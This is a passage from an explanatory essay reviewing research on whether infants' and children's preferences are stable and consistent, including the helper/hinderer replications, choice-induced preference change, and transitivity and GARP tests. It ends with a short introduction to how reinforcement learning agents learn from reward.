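Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues (2026) retested babies after about six months, a much longer interval, in *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?*. At each test, babies heard two minutes of made-up words that followed a pattern, such as "ga ti ga" or "ga ti ti". The researchers then measured whether the babies listened longer to new words that broke the pattern. A score above 0.5 meant they did. The average was 0.499 at the first test and 0.506 at the second, so the babies as a group showed no preference at either test. A much larger ManyBabies project with 650 infants had also found no group preference.

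Individual babies could still have had stable preferences if some always favoured new patterns and others familiar ones, cancelling out in the average. But among the 66 babies with usable scores from both tests, Wagner and colleagues found at best very weak evidence of this. A baby whose first score was one standard deviation above average scored only about 0.01 above average on the second test, compared with a standard deviation of 0.068. The researchers stress that babies change a great deal in six months, so two tests that far apart can't show whether the measure is unreliable or the babies' preferences changed as they developed.

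### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published an experiment on whether babies prefer helpful characters. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill, then saw one character push it up and another push it down. When the researchers offered both characters, all twelve 6-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen 10-month-olds chose the helper. In a later puppet show by Hamlin and Wynn, one puppet helped another to open a box and a third slammed it shut. Three-quarters of 9-month-olds chose the helper.

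Other laboratories found weaker effects or none. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried the box show twice. In the first attempt, 15 of 24 babies chose the helper. The second attempt included changes Hamlin had suggested. This time 12 of 24 chose the helper, and 17 chose the puppet on the right.

Damian Scarf and colleagues had earlier argued that babies in the hill experiment liked the climber's bouncing at the top, which only the helper's scene included. When they varied which scene included bouncing, babies chose the character from the scene that had it. Hamlin replied in 2015 that Scarf's climber did not look steadily up the hill, so babies may not have understood what it wanted. In her video version, babies preferred the helper when the climber looked towards the top, whether or not the climber bounced.

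ManyBabies4, a large replication whose team included Hamlin, used that video version. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers (2025)* reports the results from 37 laboratories on five continents. The researchers tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. Of the babies who saw the social scenes, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other.

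The percentages imply that 149 of 302 babies chose the helper. If the true rate were 64 per cent, roughly the average of later studies in which parents could not see the choice, we would expect about 193. The shortfall is far too large to be sampling error. Defenders of the original finding can reply that the project tested only one scenario, that babies may respond more strongly to live puppets, and that 44 per cent of the babies tested were left out of the analysis. The researchers acknowledge that the preference may be weaker than earlier estimates or develop later. But the result is strong evidence against a large preference for the helper in the hill video at these ages. The video format alone doesn't explain the failure, because Hamlin had found a preference using it.

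### The same puppets, five times

Each baby in these experiments made one choice, so even a successful replication would not have shown that any baby's preference was stable. Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues (2017), in *Stability of infants’ preference for prosocial others*, showed 20 babies the box show and then had each one choose between the helper and the hinderer five times. Thirteen chose the helper the first time, but only five of those 13 chose it the second time. Two babies chose it four times, and none chose it all five times.

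Nighbor and colleagues emphasise that nine of the 20 babies chose the same side at least four times. This is weaker evidence of a side habit than it looks, because we would expect seven or eight to do so if every choice were a coin flip. We would also expect about four to choose the helper at least four times, so the babies chose the helper no more consistently than they would have by chance.

The repeated choices count against the explanation that some babies always wanted the helper and the rest chose at random. If 30 per cent always wanted the helper, this could produce a first-choice rate of 65 per cent, but about six of the 20 babies should then have chosen it every time, and none did. The first choice might still be the best measure, because a baby who has just touched one puppet may want to try the other. Choosing might also change the preference.

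*Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants’ Preference for Similar Others* (Cruz-Khalili, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence of side habits. The study tested whether babies prefer a puppet that likes the same food as they do. In one experiment, 15 of 20 babies chose the same side at least four times out of five. In another, 18 of 24 did, although half of them had already made several choices. If babies chose sides at random, the expected numbers would be about 7.5 and 9. The puppets changed sides between trials, so a baby that always reached to the right would seem to change its mind about the puppets even if it preferred one of them.

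Cruz-Khalili and colleagues also tested whether parents influence the choice. They falsely told ten parents that their baby had privately chosen graham crackers over green beans. Only three of the babies then chose the puppet that liked crackers, though most should have if their parents had been steering them towards it. A test of ten babies can't rule out a small influence.

Infants sometimes choose more consistently. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamlin and Wynn in which 48 infants, aged 16 months on average, chose four times between red and purple Cheerios. Fourteen chose the same colour every time, compared with about six expected by chance. This could be a stable preference for a colour, but the published description does not mention switching the bowls' positions, so the infants may have kept reaching to the same side.

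### Sweet and bitter

The evidence for an early preference is much stronger for tastes. Newborns make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes. In the 1970s, Jeanette Desor and colleagues found that newborns also drink more sugar solution than plain water, and still more when the solution is sweeter. They might drink more only because sugar makes them suck harder. But facial expressions and the amount drunk have different weaknesses as measures, and both indicate that newborns respond positively to sweetness.

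Some taste preferences develop after birth. Newborns are fairly indifferent to moderately salty water, but infants begin to prefer it to plain water at around four to six months. Infants tested before and after that period could give different results even with a perfect measure, because their preference has changed.

As with speech, a group preference for sweetness doesn't show that differences between babies are stable. If nearly all babies strongly prefer sugar to quinine, a baby will probably make the same choice next week, but the baby with the strongest preference this week may not have the strongest next week. The repeated choice matters more than the correlation between babies' scores in the two weeks for deciding whether a baby has a stable ranking.

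### Working out what someone else wants

Babies also form expectations about other people's preferences, which is different from having preferences of their own. In 2017, Shari Liu and colleagues showed 10-month-olds an animated character that would jump a high barrier to reach one goal but only a lower barrier to reach another. When the character then chose between the goals, the babies looked longer if it picked the one it had made less effort to reach. The researchers took longer looking as a sign of surprise, and concluded that the babies had used the character's effort to infer how much it valued each goal.

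In an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, a woman showed pleasure when she tasted broccoli and disgust when she tasted crackers, then held out her hand and asked for some food. Most of the children preferred the crackers. Broccoli made up 12.5 per cent of the 14-month-olds' offers, compared with 69 per cent of the 18-month-olds'. The younger children may have assumed that everyone shares their tastes.

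Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explain this change with a model in which children infer other people's utilities from their choices. In the model, the probability that someone chooses an option rises exponentially with its utility:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

If one toy has a utility of 2 and another has a utility of 1, the person takes the first about 73 per cent of the time. A child using the model infers the utilities that probably produced the person's choices. With few observations, the child can reasonably assume that everyone has the same preferences, because this is simpler. As the child sees more choices that this assumption explains badly, it becomes more reasonable to think that people differ.

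Lucas and colleagues also apply the model to an experiment with 3- and 4-year-olds, and it fits the results well. The children watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. When only 18 per cent of the toys were red discs, the puppet would have done this by chance about once in 5,000 attempts. Asked twice which toy the puppet liked, children in this condition chose the red discs an average of 1.67 times. When the box held only red discs, the average was 0.96.

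The model assumes that children expect other people's preferences to be stable. It does not cover whether the children's own choices fit a stable utility function, and the experiments did not test this. A child who understands that a squirrel consistently likes red discs could still choose differently each time they are offered a toy.

### The missing third pair

Testing transitivity requires the same baby's choices on all three pairs of three options, so one choice per baby is not enough. Pooling single choices from different babies tests only whether the group's choices are transitive. None of the experiments described above on babies' own choices offered all three pairs, and tests of transitivity in children's own choices have mostly started with preschoolers.

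In 2014, Yi Mou and colleagues showed 16-month-olds a person who chose one object over a second, and the second over a third. The infants then seemed to expect the person to choose the first over the third. This is evidence that infants expect other people's preferences to be transitive, but not that infants' own preferences are.

Taste would be a good place to start testing babies' own preferences. Researchers could offer the same baby three liquids of different sweetness, two at a time, and repeat every pair on several days, switching which side each liquid is on. They could compare the baby's facial expressions with how much it drank, and record when it had last fed, since hunger might change its choices. Three sugar solutions of similar strength would make a harder test than sugar, water and quinine.

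## Whether choosing changes the preference in infants, young children and capuchins

Offering a baby the same choice twice is a good check on its preference only if the first choice doesn't change that preference. Revealed preference depends on a similar assumption, because it treats a choice as evidence of a ranking that already existed. Social psychologists have long suspected that choosing also changes what people like. In an experiment that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower.

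The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. It holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs, attitudes and actions conflict. Someone who has turned down an item they liked can reduce the conflict by liking it less. The largest multi-laboratory attempt to replicate a different classic dissonance experiment failed, as Sleegers (2024) discusses in *When replication fails*. But choosing could change preferences even if this explanation is wrong.

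### Stickers and sweets

Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007), in *The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance*, adapted Brehm's experiment for young children and monkeys. Thirty four-year-olds rated foam stickers by matching them to six faces, which ran from no smile to a large one. The researchers picked out sets of three stickers that a child had matched to the same face, and labelled them A, B and C at random. Half the children chose A or B to take home, then chose between the rejected sticker and C. They took C 63.0 per cent of the time. The experimenter gave the other children A or B at random. These children then chose between the leftover sticker and C, and took C 47.2 per cent of the time.

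Six capuchins did a similar task with M&M's. The researchers timed how long each monkey took to fetch each colour and grouped colours whose times did not differ significantly. Each monkey chose once between two colours, then chose ten times between the rejected colour and a third. On average, the monkeys took the third colour 60.0 per cent of the time. In control sessions, the experimenter blocked access to one of the first two colours, so the monkey had to take the other. The monkeys then took the third colour 38.3 per cent of the time, significantly less than half.

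Egan and colleagues suggest that the monkeys in the control thought the experimenter had kept the better sweet for herself. If so, the control made the monkeys value the withheld colour more, and the difference of almost 22 percentage points is larger than the effect of choosing.

### Two times in three

Keith Chen, who had run the capuchin token market with Santos, raised an objection in 2008 and developed it with Jane Risen. The child may slightly prefer one of three equally rated stickers to another, and the six-face rating scale may be too coarse to show it. Holden (2008), in *Testing for Cognitive Dissonance*, independently made the same objection and listed the six possible orders of preference among the three stickers. Before the child chooses, all six orders are equally likely.

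| Child's order, best first | Would the child take A over B? | Would the child take C over B? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | No |
| A, C, B | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | Yes |
| B, A, C | No | No |
| B, C, A | No | No |
| C, B, A | No | Yes |

A child who takes A over B must rank the stickers A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B, and C ranks above B in two of these orders. If the three orders are equally likely, a child whose preferences never change should therefore take C over B two times in three. The first choice shows that B probably ranked low before the child rejected it.

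The control does not answer this objection. When the experimenter picks the first sticker at random, the pick reveals nothing about how the child ranks the stickers. If B is the leftover sticker, all six rankings are still possible, and C ranks above B in three of them. With fixed preferences, children should therefore choose C 67 per cent of the time when they made the first choice and 50 per cent when the experimenter did, fairly close to the 63.0 and 47.2 per cent that Egan and colleagues found.

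The figure of 67 per cent assumes that a child always takes the sticker it prefers. Suppose it does so only 80 per cent of the time. The rejected sticker is then the less preferred of the first two with probability 0.8, so C is better than the rejected sticker with probability

0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

The child takes C with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Fixed preferences can therefore produce anything from 50 to 67 per cent, depending on how reliably children choose. The children's 63 per cent might reflect fixed preferences alone, or less reliable choices together with a real change in preference.

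Holden repeated the experiment with 30 children near Oslo and also asked whether they liked the first two stickers equally. In 112 of 141 cases, they preferred one of the two stickers they had rated the same, which supports the assumption behind the objection. But the children took C only 51.9 per cent of the time after choosing, compared with 57.4 per cent when the experimenter had picked. The difference was not significant, so Holden found no sign that choosing mattered. He suggests the stickers were so similar in appeal that the children chose somewhat arbitrarily.

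All 30 children also chose among stickers they had not rated, which probably differed more in appeal. Here they took the third sticker 68.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly what fixed preferences predict. Dissonance theory predicts little change after an easy choice, so fixed preferences better explain this result.

Chen and Risen demonstrated the problem in adults by having them rate the items twice before choosing, as Izuma and Murayama (2013) describe in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Between the two ratings, the items people later chose rose relative to the ones they rejected, so the choice could not have caused the change. Izuma and Murayama got the same pattern when they simulated people with fixed preferences and noisy ratings.

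Despite this objection, choosing probably does change adults' preferences, but by much less than psychologists had thought. Izuma and Murayama combined four adult studies that had dealt with the objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier review, mostly of studies open to the objection, had estimated the effect at 0.61.

Holden says the objection applies equally to the capuchins, but their results are harder to explain with a fixed order of preference. The third option was always the colour the monkey had been slowest to fetch. If fetching times reflected preference at all, a monkey with fixed preferences should have taken the third colour less than two-thirds of the time.

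The first control session came two months after the monkey's first choice session and used the same three colours. The experimenter gave the monkey the colour it had chosen before and withheld the one it had rejected, so the next ten choices were between the same two colours as before. A monkey with a fixed order of preference should have made similar choices in both sessions. Egan and colleagues report averages that also include later sessions with other colours, but they found no sign that the early and late sessions differed, so the monkeys' preferences probably changed. But the change could have come from the experimenter withholding a sweet rather than from the monkey rejecting one.

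### Choosing without seeing

A blind choice avoids the objection. If a child rejects a toy without knowing which one it is, the rejection is no evidence of how the child ranks the toys. All six orders remain possible, so a child with fixed preferences should take the third toy half the time.

Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, tried this with 96 four-year-olds and three toys that differed only in colour. The experimenter showed each child all three toys, then hid two in one stocking and the third in another. The child could see the outlines of the toys but not their colours. Half the children reached into the stocking with two toys without looking and chose one. The others had to take the toy the experimenter had moved to the top. A second experimenter, who did not know which stocking had held two toys, then asked the child to choose a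 toy from either stocking, again without looking.

Of the 48 children who had chosen, 32 (66.7 per cent) took the toy from the second stocking, compared with 17 of the 48 who had not chosen (35.4 per cent). Fixed preferences predict 50 per cent here, so the first figure matches the two-thirds in Chen and Risen's objection only by coincidence.

Izuma and Murayama, drawing on a critique by Risen and Chen, object that the children's second choice was also blind. The children didn't know which colour was in which stocking, so they could not have been expressing a preference for a particular colour. Choosing could still have made them avoid the toy they had turned down, whatever its colour. But that would not show a change in their ranking of toys, which would require them to like a toy less once they could see it.

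The children in the control group also complicate the result, because they tended to prefer the stocking they had already taken a toy from. Egan and colleagues suggest that these children wanted the toy the experimenter had not let them have. The groups differ by 31 percentage points, but the children who chose were only 17 points above chance.

The researchers gave the capuchins an illusion of choice. The experimenter showed the monkey two Skittles of different colours and lowered both hands into a box of wood shavings, but secretly left only one sweet there. After the monkey found it, the experimenter pretended to take the other out of the shavings, so the monkey could think it had chosen between them. In the control, she openly hid only one sweet. In both conditions, the monkey then chose ten times between the colour it had not received and a third colour.

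Seven monkeys took the third colour 60 per cent of the time after the illusory choice and 49 per cent of the time in the control. Egan and colleagues give p = 0.03 for the difference, which is the one-sided value. A two-sided test on the same data gives about 0.065. The 60 per cent was not significantly above chance on a one-sided or two-sided test.

Izuma and Murayama also object to the use of ten test choices. If choosing changes preferences, each test choice could have changed the monkey's preference before the next one, so the total does not cleanly measure the effect of the first choice. This affects the estimated size of the effect more than its direction, because a monkey with no initial preference might drift towards either colour, and across many monkeys such drifts should cancel out. With only seven monkeys, though, they could easily leave a difference between the averages.

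### Babies who can see the toys

Silver, Stahl and colleagues (2020) tested for the effect in 189 infants across seven experiments, reported in *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*. The babies were 10 to 20 months old, according to *How do our choices influence our preferences?*, a summary by the brain-training company HappyNeuron. In one experiment, the researchers placed two blocks far apart and let each baby move towards one. They then offered the baby the rejected block and a new one, and 73 per cent chose the new block.

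In another experiment, the babies showed no particular attraction to novelty. Silver and colleagues had also tested the appeal of the blocks beforehand. They conclude that the babies' preferences had really changed, and that neither novelty nor existing attitudes to the blocks explained their choices.

The 73 per cent alone does not support that conclusion, because babies with fixed preferences would choose the new block up to two-thirds of the time. The seven experiments averaged 27 babies each, and in a group that size a true rate of two-thirds could easily produce 73 per cent by chance. The objection does not depend on novelty, so ruling novelty out does not answer it. Showing that the blocks are equally popular is not enough either, because if a third of babies prefer each colour, each baby still has a favourite that can guide both of its choices. Only an experiment that stops a baby's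 favourites from guiding the first choice can answer the objection.

### Toddlers who can't

In *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age*, Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues (2022) had 200 children aged 16 to 36 months choose between two toys without seeing them, then tested their preferences for the chosen and rejected toys against a neutral toy. Children aged 26 to 36 months preferred the chosen toy to the neutral one, and the neutral one to the rejected one. An attraction to new toys could explain why they preferred the neutral toy to the rejected one, but not why they preferred the chosen toy to the neutral one. Children may also value a toy more because they have had it, but this would not explain why they avoided the rejected toy.

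The younger children showed no such preferences. An earlier summary of the study, *Does cognitive dissonance depend on self-concept?* (2021), gives a Bayes factor of 12.5 for the effect developing between the ages of one and two, meaning that the results were 12.5 times as likely if it develops over that period as if it does not. The researchers had expected the effect to emerge along with children's self-concept, because some versions of dissonance theory say that people change their preferences to protect their self-image. But the effect was unrelated to the measures of self-concept. The Bayes factor was 0.2, so the results were five times as likely if there was no relation as if there was one.

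This design meets Chen and Risen's objection. It provides the best evidence that choosing changes preferences in children aged about two and over, and evidence against the effect in younger children. Silver and colleagues' study and the Copenhagen study both included children aged 16 to 20 months, so their results are in tension.

The babies who could see the blocks may have been following preferences they already had, or a blind choice may be too hard for babies. To devalue a toy it rejected unseen, a child has to understand that the toy now in front of it is the one it left behind. Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues speculate that the effect depends partly on a growing ability to represent things abstractly. If so, babies might devalue a block they saw and rejected but not one they rejected unseen. The Copenhagen result is therefore stronger evidence against the effect for blind choices than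 for choices in general.

### A ranking that choices create

If choosing changes preferences, a chooser could become consistent without starting with any ranking. Suppose a child has no preference among toys A, B and C, so each starts with a score of 0. The child takes the toy with the higher score, or picks at random when the scores are equal. After each choice, the chosen toy gains a point and the rejected toy loses one.

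| Pair offered | Child takes | Scores afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, by coin toss | 1, −1, 0 |
| B and C | C | 1, −2, 1 |
| A and C | A, by coin toss | 2, −2, 0 |

The child now ranks A over C over B. If the three pairs keep appearing equally often, it will never contradict this ranking. Its first three choices will be transitive regardless of the order of the pairs or how the coin lands, whereas a child who tossed a coin every time would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A utility function would fit the child's choices perfectly, and the scores would also cause its later choices. But the scores would reflect accidents of the child's history, and another child who started out the same could end up with the opposite ranking.

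The ranking would also depend on which toys the experimenter offered next. If the child chose between B and C three more times, C's score would rise to 3, and the child would then choose C over A. If the child's preferences depended only on the toys, those extra choices would not change the ranking.

Real choices could build a lasting ranking like this only if their effects also lasted. One research group retested adults after three years, but Izuma and Murayama point out that it did not report a significant difference from the control at that stage. When the capuchins met the same colours two months later, they apparently no longer avoided the one they had rejected, although the experimenter withheld that colour, which may have hidden a lasting effect. Most of the babies who first chose the helpful puppet in Nighbor and colleagues' experiment chose the other one next, which is hard to explain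 if choosing the helpful puppet had made them like it much more.

Choosing could have made the heavily trained macaques somewhat more consistent, because a small effect can build up over long training. But these experiments on children and capuchins used toys and sweets of similar appeal, so they provide no evidence that choosing can reverse a strong preference. Choosing also can't explain every preference, since newborns respond differently to sweet and bitter tastes before they have had much chance to choose anything.

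## When children's choices become consistent

Researchers can test a child's ranking of toys for consistency if the child will answer enough questions, whether the ranking existed before the child's choices or grew out of them. Babies won't answer enough questions, but many children can by age three or four.

### Six toys in every pairing

Garon, Doucet and Inness (2024), in *Decomposing decision-making in preschoolers*, tested 144 children from Canadian daycare centres, whose average age was just over four. Each child first ranked six toys by picking its favourite, then its favourite of the remaining five, and so on. The child then saw pictures of all 15 possible pairs of toys, one pair at a time, and pointed to the toy it liked better. The researchers counted a transitivity error for each of the 20 possible sets of three toys in which the child's choices formed a cycle.

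Each child's score was the number of errors divided by the number of possible errors, and the average score was 0.20. The paper does not specify the number of possible errors. If it is 20, the number of sets of three toys, the average child produced four cycles, hardly better than the five expected from coin tosses. If it is eight, the most cycles that 15 choices among six toys can contain, the average child produced only 1.6.

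Older preschoolers were no more consistent in their toy choices than younger ones (the correlation between age and errors was −0.01). They were better at learning which coloured boxes hid a coin and which hid a pirate (a correlation with age of 0.46), and they waited longer for a larger reward (0.33). The age range was therefore wide enough to show some kinds of development, though the toy choices may have been too noisy to show a small improvement.

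Children who made more transitivity errors also switched more often between two decks in a card game, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.20 after the first ten cards. But they chose the more profitable deck about as often as other children. The number of errors was almost unrelated to how long children waited for rewards or how well they chose between safe and risky options. So a preschooler who chooses consistently among toys may not be good at other decisions.

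### Chips and juice

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids* (2001), gave a budget test to undergraduates and to schoolchildren aged about 7 and 11. Each participant saw 11 lists of three to seven bundles of potato chip bags and juice boxes, and chose one bundle from each list. Every list contained the whole-number combinations on one budget line, so the children didn't have to do arithmetic with prices. At the end, the researchers picked one list and gave each participant their chosen bundle from it.

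The researchers counted a choice as a violation if it broke GARP in combination with any other choice, so a participant could have up to 11 violations. The last row of the table comes from simulated choosers who picked bundles at random, with each bundle as likely to be picked as it was among the real participants.

| Group | Participants | Average violations | No violations | Average efficiency index |
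|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| About 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choice | simulated | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

When the simulated choosers picked every bundle on a list equally often, they averaged 8.9 violations and an efficiency index of 0.65. The 7-year-olds did much better than either kind of random chooser. They had about twice as many violations as the 11-year-olds, but their efficiency index was nearly as high, so most of their violations were probably small.

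The 11-year-olds were about as consistent as the undergraduates. A harder test might separate the two groups, so consistency may still improve after 11. Harbaugh and colleagues likewise warn that 7-year-olds who pass this test might fail a more demanding one.

For 37 of the 11-year-olds, the researchers also had scores from a school mathematics test. Children with higher scores had slightly fewer violations, but the link was not statistically significant, and the scores accounted for only 1.4 per cent of the variation. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, and with so few children the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. The result rules out a very strong link with mathematical ability but not a moderate one.

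### Every set of four pens

*Exploring Choice Errors in Children* (Caliari, Dardanoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test of preferences than a budget test, run with primary school pupils in and around Naples. Each pupil chose one pen from each of the 11 possible sets of two or more that can be made from four pens, and did the same with four pencils. A short nature video separated the choices. The researchers then checked whether one ranking could explain all of a pupil's choices. No ranking could if the choices between pairs formed a cycle, or if the pupil's preference between two items changed when others were present.

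A child choosing at random would pass this test on average once in 864 attempts, because only 24 of the 20,736 ways to choose from the 11 sets match a ranking of the four pens. The share of pupils who chose consistently rose from 14 per cent in the first year of school to 47 per cent in the fifth, when pupils are 10 or 11. Even the youngest group did far better than chance, though most of them contradicted themselves at least once.

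Like Harbaugh and colleagues, Caliari and colleagues compared different children at each age. Both teams found that consistency improves considerably during primary school.

### From toys to lotteries and sharing

In *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) asked children aged 5 to 11 to choose between pairs of toys, pairs of lotteries and different ways of sharing with another child. Consistency developed differently in the three domains. With toys, children became more consistent as they learned what they liked most and least. With sharing, they gradually learned which options they liked most, while with lotteries they gradually learned which they liked least.

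Caliari and colleagues also tested older pupils with lotteries, about five months after the pens and pencils. A token dropped through rows of pins into one of eight equally likely pockets, and the pupil won if it landed above a yellow square on a strip of paper. In one task, pupils chose among strips with five, six and seven yellow squares. Only about 55 per cent chose the strip with seven, and the improvement between the third and fifth years was small and not significant.

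In another task, pupils chose two of three strips and won if either had a yellow square under the token. The strips had five, four and two yellow squares. The strip with four covered only pockets that the strip with five already covered, while the strip with two covered two new ones, so the best pair was the strips with five and two. The share of pupils who chose this pair rose from 32 per cent in the third year to 56 per cent in the fifth.

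The 2026 version of *Exploring Choice Errors in Children* reports that errors of different types were correlated within a domain but broadly independent across domains. Pupils who made contradictory choices between pens were therefore not much more likely than others to choose a bad lottery. Each lottery task recorded only one answer per pupil, a crude measure that could hide a real connection between the domains. Even so, pupils who chose the best strip in the first lottery task had about twice the odds of choosing the best pair, rather than the overlapping pair, in the second. They did those two tasks close together, which might have strengthened the link.

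The evidence so far suggests that how consistently a child chooses among objects is a poor guide to how well the child chooses among lotteries. Whether it predicts how consistently the child chooses among lotteries is less clear, because a child who picks the strip with fewer winning squares is choosing badly but not necessarily inconsistently.

### Why children improve

Young children's preferences may be unsettled, or poorly known to the children themselves, and become clearer with age. Or their preferences may be clear enough from the start, and children may make fewer random errors as their attention and memory improve. A third possibility is that children learn a simple rule, such as always taking the bundle with the most juice, which produces consistent choices without much weighing of the options.

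Caliari and colleagues model errors as failures of attention. In their model, a child notices each item with probability γ and takes its favourite among the items it notices. When there are two items, and the child notices at least one, it takes the one it prefers with probability

γ / (1 − (1 − γ)²) = 1 / (2 − γ).

For pencils at the school in the poorest area, the researchers estimate that γ rose from 0.67 in the first year to 0.92 in the fifth. Pupils would therefore take the pencil they preferred 75 per cent of the time in the first year and 93 per cent in the fifth. At the school in the most prosperous area, γ rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The difference between the schools was significant in the first year but not in the fifth.

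The model assumes that each child has a fixed ranking and that every error comes from inattention. A rise in γ therefore only restates the fall in errors, and would appear even if children made fewer errors because their preferences had become clearer.

The pattern of errors is more useful for telling these explanations apart. If children simply overlook items, as in the model, a child with γ at 0.67 will choose wrongly 25 per cent of the time for every pair, however much it prefers one item to the other. Cycles should then be as common among sets that include its favourite as among sets that don't. But Brocas and Carrillo's (2020) summary of their research for young readers, *What Does It Mean to Choose Rationally?*, reports that the 5-year-olds' cycles occurred mostly among toys they liked neither most nor least. This is good evidence that their errors were not just lapses of attention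 that affect all items equally.

Brocas and Carrillo conclude that 5-year-olds know their favourite and least favourite toys but have trouble ranking those in between. However, random errors could produce the same pattern if children mostly confuse toys they like about equally. If a child ranks five toys and only makes mistakes between neighbours in the ranking, a cycle can occur in just three sets: the top three toys, the middle three and the bottom three. The middle toy belongs to all three sets, while the favourite and the least favourite belong to one each. Cycles would therefore be concentrated in the middle even though the child has a complete and unchanging ranking.

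Caliari and colleagues asked pupils to rate each pen and pencil from 1 to 5, and those who gave more distinct ratings chose more consistently, which is some separate evidence that clearer preferences matter. But γ was still about 0.15 higher in the fifth year than in the first after the researchers controlled for these ratings, parents' education, the school and scores on a test of abstract reasoning. Either something else also improves with age, or a five-point scale is too coarse to capture how clear a child's preferences are. Brocas and colleagues also found that children who knew their own preferences better chose more consistently, and that neither attentional control nor the ability to reason about transitive relations fully explained how consistency develops.

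If better attention were the main cause, we would also expect a child's errors with objects and lotteries to decline together, and the Naples results show little sign of this. Still, attention probably has some effect. Harbaugh and colleagues let participants review and change their choices. Among 7-year-olds who started with the same number of violations, those who changed more choices ended with fewer. Changing choices did not significantly help the 11-year-olds or undergraduates. We would expect this pattern if some of the youngest children's contradictions were slips they could correct by looking again.

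People can choose consistently by following a simple rule. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their experiment on economics faculty and graduate students, most of whom took bundles at the ends of the budget lines because they knew this would satisfy GARP. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues found that older adults relied on simple rules more than younger adults did. This helped them stay consistent when choosing between two goods, but with three goods they were less consistent than younger adults. A child who follows such a rule should therefore pass a two-good test by taking end bundles almost every time, then do worse when the rule no longer determines which bundle to choose. Harbaugh and colleagues do not report how often the children took end bundles, so we can't tell how many were following a rule.

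A child can make few cycles without ranking all the toys. Suppose a child always takes its favourite of six toys, always rejects its least favourite and chooses at random between the rest. Cycles can then occur only in the four sets of three, out of 20, that leave out both of those toys. The child will average one cycle, compared with five for a child who always chooses at random. This could explain much of the improvement in a young child's score. But the 11-year-olds in the experiments by Brocas and colleagues made almost no cycles, so they must also have ordered the toys in the middle.

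For toys, the evidence suggests that clearer preferences are an important cause of older children's more consistent choices, and that fewer slips contribute somewhat. A better test would offer each child every pair of toys several times on one day and several times again a few weeks later. The toy a young child chooses most often from each pair should usually be the same on both days if the child has settled preferences but makes random errors, and should often change if the preferences are unsettled.

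That test would also measure stability, which the infant retests were meant to measure and these experiments were not. In Naples, 27 pupils did the pen and pencil task twice, about half a year apart, but the main analysis used only their later choices. Comparing each pupil's two rankings would be a useful start.

### Seven-year-olds and worms

The test with six toys is fairly close to the one Yamada gave to marmosets. The marmosets made cycles in about 5 per cent of sets of three when hungry and 16 per cent when sated. The preschoolers made them in 8 or 20 per cent, depending on how Garon and colleagues calculated their score. Even this comparison is rough, because the marmosets were choosing food while the children were pointing at pictures, and because the rate of cycles depends on how similar the options are.

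Budget tests of children and animals are harder to compare. Harbaugh and colleagues note that 87 per cent of rats and 81 per cent of pigeons bought less of a good after a compensated price rise, which is the consistent response. Only 26 per cent of the 7-year-olds had no violations, but each child had to avoid contradictions among 11 choices. A typical animal experiment compared consumption before and after a single price change. Harbaugh and colleagues consider the animal tests much less rigorous.

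The roundworms had no violations, compared with the 7-year-olds' average of 4.3, but their test was much easier to pass. It used averages of worms that each made one choice, and random choosers would usually pass it. Each child was judged on their own choices, in a test that about 98 per cent of random choosers would fail.

Averaging alone could make the children look as consistent as the worms. If a large group of children picked bundles at random, their average choice from each list would be near the middle of the budget line, so the group would satisfy GARP even though almost every child would fail it. A fair comparison would require either averaging the 7-year-olds' choices from each list or testing a single worm on all 11 budget lines.

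## What differs in reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Experimenters can offer it every pair of options thousands of times, whereas they have to stop testing children who get bored. They can also copy the agent and test the copies under different conditions. This makes its preferences much easier to measure than an animal's, but it acquires them differently, so findings about animals may not apply to it.

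### How reward trains an agent

At each step, the agent observes a state, such as its position in a maze, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy determines which action it takes in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the discounted sum of rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is usually between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, food worth 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the sum.

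Many agents store an estimate of this sum for each action in each state. They correct the estimate using a prediction error, much as dopamine neurons are thought to help animals do, but the error also includes what the agent expects to happen next:

error = r + γV′ − V

V is the stored value of the action the agent just took, and V′ is the stored value of the best action in the state it reached. Suppose V is 0.5, the agent gets no reward, and V′ is 0.8. The error is 0 + 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. If the agent corrects V by a tenth of the error, V rises to 0.522, even without a reward. Over many trips, value spreads back from the food to the steps that lead to it.

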